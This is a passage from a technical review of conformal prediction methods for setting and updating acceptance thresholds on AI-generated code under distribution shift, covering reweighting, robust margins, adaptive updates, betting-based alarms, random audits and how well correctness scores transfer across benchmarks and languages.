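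If the limit on errors in accepted code is small, a margin for shift quickly uses it up. By the bound derived earlier, a shift of ρ can raise the error rate by ρ/a, where a is the acceptance rate. With a limit of 5%, an acceptance rate of 50% and ρ = 0.01, the calibration limit must be 5% − 2% = 3%. Among 500 accepted programs, the operator can allow 9 errors instead of 18. At ρ = 0.025, the calibration limit is zero and no threshold can qualify.

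A margin can protect against changes that weights cannot detect. For example, a library release that breaks working programs changes the joint distribution of problems and outcomes, and the guarantee covers this change if it is within the chosen distance. *Robust Validation* argues that pure covariate shift is no more plausible in practice than other kinds of shift, and that estimating weights is "likely impossible in high-dimensional scenarios". *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) objects that a single distance does not distinguish a new mix of problems from a change in the outcomes for the same problem. An operator can observe the mix, so a margin that also covers the worst possible mix is often larger than necessary. The paper proposes a method that treats the two kinds of change separately.

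### Where the distance comes from

The guarantee holds only if the shift stays within the chosen distance, and calibration data can't show how much future problems will differ from past ones. *Robust Validation* suggests looking at how much coverage varies within the calibration set. Its algorithm picks a random direction in the space of problem features and, among all slices of the data along it that contain at least a chosen share of the problems, finds the one with the worst coverage. It repeats this for many directions, then sets the threshold so that coverage on the worst slice reaches the target in most of them. A faster version uses regression to find one direction in which scores get worse.

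The paper calls this procedure heuristic and describes the "right" level of robustness as an open question. The size of the smallest slice matters. One of the paper's experiments used slices with at least a third of the data. In the running example, such a slice could contain all 100 library problems but would also need about 233 algorithmic ones, so library problems would make up only 30% of it. The error rate among accepted code in that slice is 10.4%, well below the 16% the system has when half of the problems call a library.

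The method did well on real changes in data, using new test sets that other researchers had built for two image benchmarks by carefully following the original instructions. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images with a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images with a target of 90%. The robust thresholds gave higher coverage with all three ways of choosing the distance, and the prediction sets were not much larger. Ordinary coverage fell 7 to 10 points short of its target even though the new test sets repeated the original procedure, so it is also risky to calibrate on a public benchmark and assume that similar problems will behave alike.

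### A threshold for each kind of problem

An operator who can sort problems into kinds may not need to predict the new mix. If each kind has its own threshold and coverage is at least 90% within every kind, coverage over any mix is also at least 90%, because it is an average of these values. Similarly, the overall error rate among accepted programs can't exceed the highest rate for any kind, because it is the average of the rates for each kind, weighted by their shares of the accepted programs.

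In the running example, the threshold for algorithmic problems can stay the same because their error rate is 2%. Library problems need a higher threshold because 30% of their accepted programs are wrong. If no library threshold meets the limit, the system must withhold all library code. Its error rate then stays at 2% under any mix of the two problem types, but after the shift to an even mix it accepts only 25% of problems instead of 50%.

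The operator also needs to test enough problems of each kind. For both guarantees to hold with 90% confidence, the operator can give each a δ of 5%. Showing that the error rate for library code is below 5% then requires at least 59 accepted library programs with no errors. If a strict threshold accepts one library problem in ten, the operator would have to test about 590 library problems, but the calibration set has 100. An operator who expects more library requests would benefit from testing more library problems than their current share suggests.

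Separate thresholds for each kind of problem stay valid when the mix of those kinds changes, but not when the problems within a kind change or when a kind appears that was missing from calibration. For example, a system calibrated without Rust problems has no threshold for its first Rust request. Using the Python threshold would be a guess, so the system should abstain.

### Thresholds that depend on features

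Real problems belong to several groups at once. A request can be long, use a library and come from a new customer. Calibrating separately for every combination would leave very few problems in each. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, instead fit a single function that sets the threshold from the problem's features.

Gibbs and colleagues observe that an ordinary conformal threshold minimises a loss based on the gap between each reference program's score and the threshold. The loss is (1 − α) times the gap when the program scores below the threshold (a miss) and α times the gap when it scores above (a success). With α = 10%, a miss adds nine times as much loss per unit of gap as a success, so the total loss is lowest when there are about nine successes for every miss. They replace the single threshold with a weighted sum of features and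 choose the weights that minimise the total loss. With one feature for each group, the nine-to-one balance then holds within every group, even if the groups overlap.

The fit has to include the new problem to make it exchangeable with the calibration problems, but the new problem's reference score is unknown. The method therefore treats each candidate program in turn as the reference program, refits the threshold with its score, and includes the candidate if its score reaches that threshold. The paper gives a faster algorithm with the same result. In simulations, the simpler approach of fitting on the calibration data alone gave clearly too little coverage when the number of features was 5% to 10% of the number of calibration problems.

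This guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α after every covariate shift whose weights can be written as a weighted sum of the chosen features. The weights in the running example, 5 for library problems and 0.556 for the rest, can be written this way. So can the weights for any other mix of the two kinds, and the operator doesn't have to know which mix will occur.

Gibbs and colleagues also bound how far coverage can exceed the target. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the excess for a group is at most g/((n + 1)q), where g is the number of groups, n is the number of calibration problems and q is the group's share of them. With 1,000 problems, two groups and a library share of 10%, the bound is 2 percentage points. With 20 groups and a share of 1%, it is 200 points, so it doesn't rule out a set that contains every program.

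Correia and Louizos point out that the operator must name the class of shifts in advance and that the method needs extra computation for each new problem. In their experiments, its prediction sets were also much larger than optimal. When the class is too rich for an exact guarantee, Gibbs and colleagues show how to estimate the coverage that remains under a given shift. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to shifts in which outcomes change together with inputs, as long as the operator can describe the possible changes in advance.

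### Sampled answers from language models

Ye, Pan and Li (2026) apply this method to language models in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*. They sample many answers to each prompt and score them with a separate verifier. For each calibration prompt, they record the best score among the correct answers. They use these scores to fit a threshold that depends on features of the prompt, then keep all new answers that pass it.

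In a simulation with 10,000 calibration prompts and a target miss rate of 10%, a single threshold missed too often on hard prompts and too rarely on easy ones. The feature-dependent threshold stayed close to the target in all ten difficulty groups. Ye and colleagues report similar results on reasoning and question-answering benchmarks, with smaller sets than the competing methods. They also offer a version with a 1 − δ guarantee, but its theorem limits the miss rate over all prompts, not within each group.

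An operator who accepts single programs cannot reuse these thresholds. To keep a correct answer in the set, the method loosens the threshold for hard prompts, because correct answers to them have worse scores. A limit on the error rate among accepted code usually requires a stricter threshold for hard prompts, as with library problems in the running example. Also, if the generator finds no correct program for 20% of library problems, no threshold on the sampled programs can raise coverage of library problems above 80%.

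A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of reweighting, worst-case margins or feature-dependent thresholds on generated code. The nearest test of reweighting is *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), which uses MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. It estimates the weights from lists of numbers that represent each prompt's meaning. When the subject area shifted, its coverage was consistently better than that of ordinary conformal prediction. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) cites a related method, CoFact, for factual claims by language models under covariate shift.

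Reweighting suits exam questions better than programming problems. It assumes covariate shift, which is more reasonable for exams because the correct answer to a question rarely changes, whereas a library update can break correct code. A prediction set for a multiple-choice question can also list every option.

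## The case for updating the threshold from observed failures

Every correction made in advance depends on a forecast of how the problems will change. An operator who doubts such forecasts can instead update the threshold using test results collected after deployment. The operator can adjust it slightly after each result, or keep it fixed while testing a sample of the accepted code and recalibrate when failures become too frequent to attribute to chance.

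### A level that moves after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the rank rule for prediction sets but let the tolerated miss rate vary. The operator uses a level αₜ in place of α to set the threshold for problem t, and changes the level once the outcome is known:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is still the target, errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which lowers the threshold and makes the next set larger. A success raises the level by 0.001. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, so the level has no net change when the miss rate is 10%.

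This method, adaptive conformal inference, assumes nothing about where the problems come from. Its proof begins by showing that the level cannot wander far. Below 0, the prediction set contains every possible program, so it cannot miss and the next change is upward. Above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the next change is downward. Each change is smaller than γ, so the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the changes over T problems then gives

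miss rate − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT),

and because the level is bounded, the gap between the miss rate and the target is at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT).

With a target of 0.1, a step of 0.01 and a starting level of 0.1, the bound after 1,000 outcomes is 0.91/10 = 0.091, so the miss rate could still be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. After 10,000 outcomes the bound is 0.0091, so the miss rate must lie between 9.1% and 10.9%.

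A larger step makes the level react faster to a shift and gives a smaller bound, but it also makes the level swing more, so the sets alternate between too large and too small. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of stocks. With a fixed level, the intervals for Fannie Mae failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The moving level kept coverage over 500-day windows within the range expected from chance alone. They show four stocks on which the fixed level clearly failed, and report that the moving level did well on all twelve they examined.

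*PromptShift-CRC* tests the update on streams of prompts whose character changes abruptly. On synthetic streams with a target of 10%, the rate of violations just after a change was 9.0% with the update and 21.4% without it. On a stream of real prompts, where the aim was to control the toxicity of a model's continuations, the corresponding rates were 9.5% and 11.2%. The paper also compares several ways of weighting past prompts, which mattered much less than the update.

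The proof requires a set that is certain to contain a correct answer, but a code generation system that can return only the programs it has sampled will miss whenever none of them is correct. If that happens more often than the target allows, the level keeps falling without any effect.

### What a long-run average allows

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the online guarantee as weaker than ordinary coverage because it holds only on average over the stream. Useless sets could meet a 10% error target exactly by containing every program for 90% of the problems and none for the other 10%.

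Bad stretches can also occur with sensible sets. Suppose a run of easy problems has raised the level to 0.5, and the problems then become hard. Each miss lowers the level by 0.009, so the method can miss 56 times in a row before the level falls below 0. Those 56 misses barely change the average over 10,000 problems, but they might be all of one team's requests that week.

*PromptShift-CRC* notes that the identity in the proof also holds within any window of K problems. The miss rate in the window exceeds the target by the drop in the level divided by Kγ, where γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, a miss rate of 30% over 100 problems corresponds to a drop of 0.2 in the level, and the method does not prevent such a drop.

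A system can also meet its target and still be useless. On a stream of multiple-choice exam questions, every online method in *PromptShift-CRC* reached its target, but the decision rule let the model answer at most 0.1% of the questions. The model, a small one from 2024, had about 60% accuracy on these questions. The high-risk end of its score distribution hardly differed between subjects, so even a fixed threshold had about the right violation rate after each change of subject.

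### Updating a threshold for accepted code

A similar update can limit the error rate among accepted code. This version is adapted from the proof above and does not come from Gibbs and Candès. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 5% and the step is 0.01. Each accepted program that turns out wrong raises the threshold by 0.0095, and each correct one lowers it by 0.0005, though never below 0. A withheld program leaves it unchanged. The system accepts nothing when the threshold is above 1, so the threshold can never exceed 1.01. If it starts at 0.8, it can rise by at most 0.21, so the number of wrong programs accepted can exceed 5% of all acceptances by at most 0.21/0.01 = 21. After 1,000 acceptances, the error rate is at most (50 + 21)/1,000 = 7.1%.

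But once the threshold passes 1, the system accepts nothing, so it receives no more outcomes and the threshold never changes again. A faulty library version could permanently stop the system from accepting code, even if its maintainers fix it within days. Counting withheld problems as successes would bring the threshold back down, but the method would then limit only the probability that code is both accepted and wrong, not the error rate among accepted code.

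*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) gives a more elaborate method for controlling the error rate among accepted answers. Its system, ExAUL, learns only from feedback on its own responses, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It weights 1,000 candidate thresholds and draws one at random for each question, favouring those with more weight. A threshold loses the most weight for an accepted wrong answer, a little for an abstention, and none for an accepted correct answer.

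One outcome can update many thresholds. If the system accepts an answer with a score of 0.7, that answer would also have passed every threshold up to 0.7, so the feedback applies to all of them. If the system abstains, it gets no feedback on whether the answer was right. It gets feedback on doubtful answers only when it happens to draw a threshold low enough to accept them. With code, this means occasionally running a program that would have failed a better threshold.

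The guarantee holds however the questions change, even if an adversary who has seen the system's earlier decisions changes them. But it takes many questions to become useful. With 1,000 thresholds, 30,000 questions, a 50% acceptance rate and 90% confidence, the bound still allows the error rate among accepted answers to exceed the limit by about 14 percentage points.

The measured results were much better than this. In simulated conversations with GPT-5.4 as the generator and a limit of 10%, the error rate had fallen to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% when the system answered everything. The method did worse when the stream mixed an easy and a hard set of questions. In streams of 60,000 questions, the error rate was about 5–7% on the easy set and 16–21% on the hard one, so the average could be satisfactory even when the error rate on hard questions was up to about twice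 the limit. When four fifths of the questions were hard, GPT-5.4's overall error rate reached 13.8% in one of the two arrangements tested. A language model judged the answers in these question-set tests and agreed with human labels about 92% of the time on a sample, so some of the measured errors may be mistakes by the judge.

### Evolving prompts without outcomes

Online methods can also update the threshold from the prompts instead of from observed failures. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this because feedback on whether a language model's answer was correct is often late or missing. The method splits an answer into claims, scores each one, and deletes those that score below the threshold. The target is that at least 90% of the filtered answers contain no false claim.

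The method sets the threshold using an old calibration set whose claims have been tested. For each new prompt, it repeats the reweighting for covariate shift described earlier, estimating how much more common each kind of prompt has become and reweighting the calibration examples to match. It keeps several estimates, each covering a different length of time, and gives more influence to those that have performed well.

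Hu and colleagues simulated four patterns of change over 2,000 medical questions. With a fixed threshold, 81% to 83% of the answers were free of false claims. *CoFact* raised this to 89% to 90%, but kept only about 72% of the claims instead of 91%. The researchers also ran *CoFact* on real user prompts in chronological order, calibrating on the first half and testing on the second. It fell short of the target for the first 50 steps and came close after step 150.

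The method needs no new outcomes, but like any reweighting for covariate shift, it cannot correct for concept shift, such as when a library release breaks programs that used to work.

### An alarm built from bets

An operator may prefer to leave the threshold alone until there is good evidence of harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that many shifts are harmless, so an alarm for every shift would cause needless recalibration. They instead track the error rate and raise an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the current rate exceeds a limit. The limit can be an upper bound on the old rate plus a tolerance, or a fixed value such as 5%.

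The lower bound has to remain valid however often the operator checks it. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated an ordinary bound with a 10% chance of error, recomputing it as data came in. The chance that it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%. A bound based on betting did not have this problem.

The bet works like this. Someone claims that the error rate among accepted code is at most 5%, and the operator bets against the claim with an imaginary fortune of 1. The operator tests a randomly chosen accepted program and multiplies the fortune by

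1 + λ(x − 0.05),

where x is 1 if the program fails and 0 if it passes, and λ is the stake. With a stake of 2, a failure multiplies the fortune by 2.9 and a success by 0.9. If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the operator loses on average.

The operator raises an alarm when the fortune reaches 20. If the claim is true throughout, the game is fair or losing, so the average final fortune can't exceed the starting fortune of 1, even if the operator stops on reaching 20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the operator keeps testing. Three failures in the first three tests would be enough to raise the alarm, since 2.9³ is about 24.

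The time to a true alarm depends on the average growth of the logarithm of the fortune. At a true error rate of 15%, this is 0.15 × ln 2.9 + 0.85 × ln 0.9, or about 0.070 per program, so reaching 20 takes about 43 programs. At 8% the average growth is negative, so this stake will usually fail to detect the problem. With a stake of 0.5, which gives factors of 1.475 and 0.975, the fortune grows on average at 8%, but reaching 20 takes about 384 programs. The operator can also put half of the fortune on each stake and add the results, which keeps the bet fair.

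| True error rate | Stake 2 | Stake 0.5 | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | shrinks on average | 384 | 473 |
| 9.8% | 322 | 196 | 227 |
| 15% | 43 | 81 | 50 |

The middle row shows the error rate that the running example reached after a library release broke code without changing any scores. The bet detects this concept shift because it uses outcomes. A better stake cannot speed up detection in the first row much. Even the best stake for an error rate of 8%, about 0.63, needs about 371 programs, because 8% is hard to tell from 5%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected delay is longer when the rise in error is smaller.

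The alarm is slower after a long quiet period because the fortune shrinks while the error rate stays low. In the running example, a stake of 2 would typically leave a fortune of about 1/19,000 after 200 tests at the original error rate of 4.8%. If the rate then jumped to 16%, the fortune would take about 157 tests to reach 20, instead of 37. The operator can avoid this delay by starting a new bet at every test and raising an alarm when any bet succeeds, but with so many bets, a false alarm will eventually happen. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a guarantee that if each bet has a false-alarm chance of δ, the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least 1/δ. For an average of at least 1,000 observations, a bet's fortune must reach 1,000 instead of 20 to raise the alarm. Detecting an error rate of 15% with a stake of 2 then takes about 98 tests.

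In experiments on images of handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas treated a 10-point increase in error as harmful. They distorted the images in several ways, and only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful. They note that, to a human viewer, this is arguably the least harmful of the distortions. In a second experiment, they tracked the coverage of prediction sets for photographs with three levels of added fog. Only the densest fog consistently lowered coverage by more than the tolerated 5 points.

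### Failures that surface late or never

Both forms of updating need outcomes, but ordinary use of generated code often reveals them late or never. A crash may show up within minutes, but a wrong rounding rule may go unnoticed until the end of the financial year, and an error in a script run only once may never be found. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that existing methods for changing data typically assume that the right answer is revealed after every prediction.

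Counting every output without a failure report as a success can hide a shift completely. Suppose the error rate in the running example has risen to 16%, but users report only 30% of the failures. The reported rate is 0.3 × 16% = 4.8%, the same as the true rate before the shift. An update that adjusts the threshold until the reported rate is 5% would settle at a true error rate of almost 17%.

Delay weakens the guarantee even if every failure is eventually observed. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses the case in which each outcome arrives a fixed number of steps late. With a delay of five, the outcome for problem 1 sets the level for problem 6, and the outcome for problem 2 sets the level for problem 7. The method therefore runs as five interleaved sequences, each of which has to settle separately. If they all start at the same level,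 the bound on the long-run gap is multiplied by the delay. In the example above, the bound after 10,000 outcomes was 0.0091, and a delay of 50 raises it to 0.455.

This is a worst case. El Halabi and Brandt argue that the practical effect of a delay depends on how it compares with the time over which old outcomes remain informative. In their simulations of forecasting errors, the ratio of these two times explained performance well for one kind of dependence over time and less well for others. For code, this suggests that bug reports that take a month to arrive are somewhat useful if the mix of problems changes over a year, but of little use if it changes every week.

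Nobody normally tests withheld code, so its outcomes are unknown. The operator can judge a stricter threshold from the accepted programs by ignoring those that score below it, but a more lenient threshold would accept some of the untested programs. If problems become easier, accepted code will fail less often, but the operator can't tell from this how far the threshold can safely be lowered.

How much the operator learns also depends on how people use the system:

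- A developer who chooses from a set of programs reveals a correct one only if the set contains it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study this kind of feedback, but they assume that all problems come from one distribution.
- A person may take over every withheld problem. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) treats abstention in this way, as a decision to process the input further. If the person writes tests for their own solution, running the same tests on the withheld program costs very little and gives the missing outcome.

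### Random audits

Running trusted tests on a random audit sample of accepted programs, soon after acceptance, makes up for missing feedback. As long as the selection doesn't depend on whether anyone has complained, the share of failures in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the error rate among all accepted programs, including errors that users would never have noticed. Complaints are still useful for fixing code, but adding the programs users complained about to the sample would inflate the estimate.

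Audits need not be equally likely for all programs, as long as the operator knows the probabilities. Each failure then counts as one divided by the probability of that audit. In the running example after the shift, the system accepts 250 algorithmic and 250 library programs, of which 5 and 75 are wrong. Suppose the operator audits 10% of the algorithmic programs and half of the library ones. On average the audits find 0.5 and 37.5 failures, and the weighted total is 0.5 × 10 + 37.5 × 2 = 80, the true number. (The simple bet described earlier needs equal probabilities.)

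Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, use the same weighting to choose a threshold when predictions produce no feedback. In each round, their method either returns a prediction set or requests the correct answer, which shows how every candidate threshold would have done. Over T rounds, it makes these requests at random in an average fraction T^(−1/3) of rounds, which is about 460 requests in 10,000 rounds and 10,000 in a million.

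The guarantee covers any sequence of problems fixed in advance, even an adversarial one, but it is loose for short streams. For 100 candidate thresholds, Skalse and colleagues' bound allows expected coverage to fall short of the chosen level by about 25 percentage points over 10,000 rounds and about 5 over a million. They also prove that choosing the questions adaptively cannot improve the guarantee in this setting. In their method, a question replaces the prediction, so it counts as a miss. A code audit need not count as a miss, because the system can both accept a program and test it.

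The alarm depends on the number of audits, not the number of accepted programs. If the operator audits one accepted program in ten, 43 audits correspond to about 430 accepted programs. At an error rate of 15%, the system therefore accepts about 65 wrong programs before the alarm sounds. At 8% with a stake of 0.5, the 384 audits correspond to 3,840 accepted programs, of which about 300 are wrong. Auditing half of the accepted programs would cut these numbers to a fifth. The number of tests per alarm would stay the same, but quiet periods would require five times as many tests.

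Audits also make adaptive conformal inference possible when most outcomes are missing. The operator selects problems at random, including those on which the system would withhold its code, and updates the level only on these. The bound then depends on the number of audited problems. If one problem in ten is audited, the bound after 10,000 problems is 0.091 instead of 0.0091. It applies to the unaudited problems only on average over the random choice of audits.

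### What each form promises and needs

Adaptive conformal inference guarantees a long-run miss rate however the problems change. It adjusts in both directions, so it also recovers when problems become easier, and no one has to decide whether a shift has occurred. But it needs outcomes for a representative sample of all problems, including withheld ones, and thousands of them before the bound is tight. Its natural guarantee is for coverage, and the versions that limit errors among accepted programs either risk accepting no programs or have to run doubtful code to observe outcomes.

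The alarm's guarantee limits false alarms, but not how many wrong programs the system accepts before a true alarm. The alarm requires tests only on accepted code, and a few dozen are enough to detect a tripling of the error rate. The threshold stays fixed between alarms, so its original guarantee holds as long as the problems resemble the calibration set. But the alarm does not provide a new threshold, so after it sounds, the operator has to withhold code or have people review it until a new calibration set is ready.

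The alarm seems the better choice for a system that runs accepted code without review. The system's operator cares about this month's accepted programs, which are hard to judge from an average over 10,000 problems. Testing 40 or 50 accepted programs is also realistic in many projects, even if someone has to write the tests by hand. Continuous updating suits settings where tests run automatically on almost every problem and a temporary excess of errors does little damage. An operator can combine the two by making small updates between alarms, but the threshold would then lose its original calibration guarantee.

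None of this evidence comes from programming tasks. A limited search found no study that applied adaptive conformal inference or risk tracking to generated code. The closest experiments concern answers to factual questions, where another model can supply feedback immediately. Without measurements of how long it takes to discover failures in accepted code, and how many are never discovered, an operator cannot rely on user reports and has to budget for audits. Monitoring signals that don't require tested outcomes, such as a change in the scores, would cost less than audits, but it is unclear whether they can detect harmful drift.

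## Whether scores keep their meaning across benchmarks, languages and time

An operator can keep the same threshold on new problems only if a given score, say 0.8, corresponds to about the same chance of correct code as it did in calibration. Correcting the threshold in advance requires part of that relationship to hold, but updating it from observed failures does not. The choice among these three options therefore depends first on how stable the relationship is.

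Most studies of this question measure ranking, usually with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random one 0.5. If three correct programs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and three wrong ones score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the correct program scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78.

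### Six scores, two benchmarks and three languages

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compare six scores that need no test runs. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each wrote ten programs per problem. Each model then read its own programs and answered Yes or No to the question of whether the program was correct. The benchmarks' tests supplied the true outcomes. The scores were:

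- Confidence, which is the probability the model gives to Yes.
- A probe, which is a logistic regression trained to predict test results from the model's hidden state (its internal numbers just before it answers).
- LAT, which looks for the direction in which the hidden states of passing and failing programs for the same problem differ most.
- Counterfactual simulation, which first finds a small part of the hidden state that controls the Yes or No. It then copies that part from one program's pass into the passes of 16 others and measures how far their answers move towards Yes.
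- A value probe, which is a logistic regression on that small part alone.
- EigenScore, which measures how widely the hidden states of several programs for one problem spread out. It scores problems, not single programs.

To test a change of benchmark, the researchers moved between LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic contest problems, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that call libraries. This is an extreme form of the change in the running example. To test a change of language, they used 454 LiveCodeBench problems from October 2024 to May 2025 in Python, C++ and Java. The table shows the AUROC for program correctness when they fitted a score on one language and evaluated it on the same language or another. EigenScore is missing because it cannot rank different programs for the same problem.

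| Score | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, other language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| LAT | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.710 |
| Value probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

Confidence loses only 0.003 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.004 for gpt-oss (the table's rounded values differ slightly), while the probe loses 0.088 and 0.166. After the change of language, three of the trained scores still outperform confidence by about 0.05 for Qwen3-Coder. For gpt-oss, no trained score is significantly better than confidence.

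The small loss for confidence shows that a temperature chosen on the wrong language does little harm, but not that a confidence of 0.8 means the same in C++ as in Python. The temperature, a single number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, is the only thing fitted in this score. Both columns also average over the same three languages, so any differences between languages cancel out.

A threshold set on one benchmark should also be used cautiously on another, because it reflects how well the score worked on the first. Campos and colleagues conclude that predictions of program correctness transfer between benchmarks, because scores fitted on LiveCodeBench rank BigCodeBench programs about as well as most scores fitted on BigCodeBench itself. For Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC ranges are 0.580–0.656 for scores fitted on LiveCodeBench and 0.590–0.688 for those fitted on BigCodeBench. But confidence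 had an AUROC of 0.815 on LiveCodeBench and 0.650 on BigCodeBench, so the ranking got much worse even though the score had transferred by this standard.

EigenScore requires no training, so a bad fit cannot make it worse, but its usefulness still depends on the benchmark. When it was used to predict whether at least half of a problem's programs pass, its AUROC for Qwen3-Coder was 0.504 on LiveCodeBench and 0.658 on BigCodeBench. For gpt-oss, it was 0.660 on LiveCodeBench and 0.518 on BigCodeBench. EigenScore compares hidden states, so these results are not evidence against the scores described earlier that compare the outputs of running programs.

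The researchers also tested whether a score predicts when the model's Yes or No is right, which would help an operator decide which verdicts to trust. Qwen3-Coder's trained scores had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.74 on LiveCodeBench but only 0.45 to 0.49 when moved to BigCodeBench, which is no better than chance. For gpt-oss, the AUROCs after the same move were 0.48 to 0.60. Two of Qwen3-Coder's scores kept AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.70 when moved from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench, about the same as confidence.

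### Why a stable ranking does not save a threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the example with six programs, a threshold of 0.85 accepts one program, and it is correct. If every score rises by 0.1, the same threshold accepts two programs, one of them wrong. The error rate among accepted programs rises from 0% to 50%, while the AUROC stays at 0.78.

AUROC also ignores how common correct programs are, because each comparison uses one correct and one wrong program. The error rate among accepted code does depend on this. If π is the share of programs that are correct, and a threshold accepts a share t of the correct programs and a share f of the wrong ones, then

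error rate = (1 − π)f / (πt + (1 − π)f).

In the study by Campos and colleagues, 41.7% of Qwen3-Coder's programs passed the tests in Python and 24.0% in C++. Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones in both languages. The error rate among accepted code is then

0.583 × 0.1 / (0.417 × 0.6 + 0.583 × 0.1) = 18.9%

in Python and

0.760 × 0.1 / (0.240 × 0.6 + 0.760 × 0.1) = 34.5%

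in C++. If the two score distributions behind these percentages are the same in both languages, so is the AUROC.

Pass rates can differ even more between benchmarks. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, passed 85% of the problems in HumanEval+ and 24% in RepoCod-s. If we again assume that a threshold accepts 60% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, the error rate among accepted solutions would be about 3% on HumanEval+ and 34% on RepoCod-s. The paper describes AUROC as a measure of the signal in a score, not directly of calibration. For example, a probe trained only on code showed some signs of also detecting errors in ordinary text, but only if its probabilities were rescaled.

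### The error rate at one fixed cut-off

The acceptance shares of 60% and 10% used so far are assumptions. Campos and colleagues do not report the error rate among accepted code at a fixed threshold, but their figures imply it for one cut-off. On every data set, a model's verdict is Yes whenever Yes is more probable than No, so accepting code with a Yes verdict applies the same threshold throughout.

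The paper gives the pass rate π, the share Y of programs that received a Yes, and the balanced accuracy B, which is the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of wrong programs rejected. These determine t and f through two equations:

πt + (1 − π)f = Y and t − f = 2B − 1.

For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, π is 55.3%, Y is 58.3% and B is 74.4%. The verdict therefore accepts about 80% of correct programs and 31% of wrong ones, and 24% of the accepted programs are wrong. The same calculation for the other data sets gives:

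| Model | Data | Programs correct | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | LiveCodeBench | 55.3% | 80% | 31% | 24% |
| Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench | 40.2% | 82% | 65% | 54% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Recent problems, Python | 41.7% | 72% | 24% | 32% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Recent problems, C++ | 24.0% | 53% | 26% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Recent problems, Java | 37.5% | 49% | 20% | 41% |
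| gpt-oss | LiveCodeBench | 80.4% | 50% | 24% | 11% |
| gpt-oss | BigCodeBench | 45.8% | 55% | 32% | 41% |
| gpt-oss | Recent problems, Python | 76.8% | 43% | 19% | 12% |
| gpt-oss | Recent problems, C++ | 68.4% | 40% | 25% | 23% |
| gpt-oss | Recent problems, Java | 59.8% | 51% | 20% | 21% |

The high error rates are not surprising, because nobody chose this cut-off to meet an error limit. But they change a great deal. From LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, the error rate more than doubles for Qwen3-Coder and almost quadruples for gpt-oss. From Python to C++, it almost doubles for both models.

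The lower pass rate explains only part of the increase. If Qwen3-Coder had accepted the same shares of correct and wrong programs on BigCodeBench as on LiveCodeBench, its error rate there would have been 37% instead of 54%. The rest comes from wrong programs that call libraries, which the model accepts twice as often as wrong contest programs. In C++, the lower pass rate alone would have raised the error rate from 32% to 52%, and the remaining 9 points come mainly from correct programs that the model no longer accepts.

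These figures also test the correction for label shift described earlier, which assumes that t and f stay the same and estimates the new share of correct programs from the acceptance rate. On BigCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder accepted 71.7% of its programs, up from 58.3%. The correction would estimate that 83% of the programs are now correct and predict an error rate of about 8%, but 40% were correct and the error rate was 54%. For the move from Python to C++, the correction predicts 62%, close to the true 61%. For Java it predicts 66%, but the true rate is 41%. An operator who sees only the acceptance rate can't tell whether the correction is accurate.

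The numbers come from one of the study's three random partitions, and the researchers had removed duplicate programs, which can change the pass rate. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. On a sample of 498 programs, reasoning raised gpt-oss's balanced accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%. Reasoning might also make a judge more stable, but the study did not test this.

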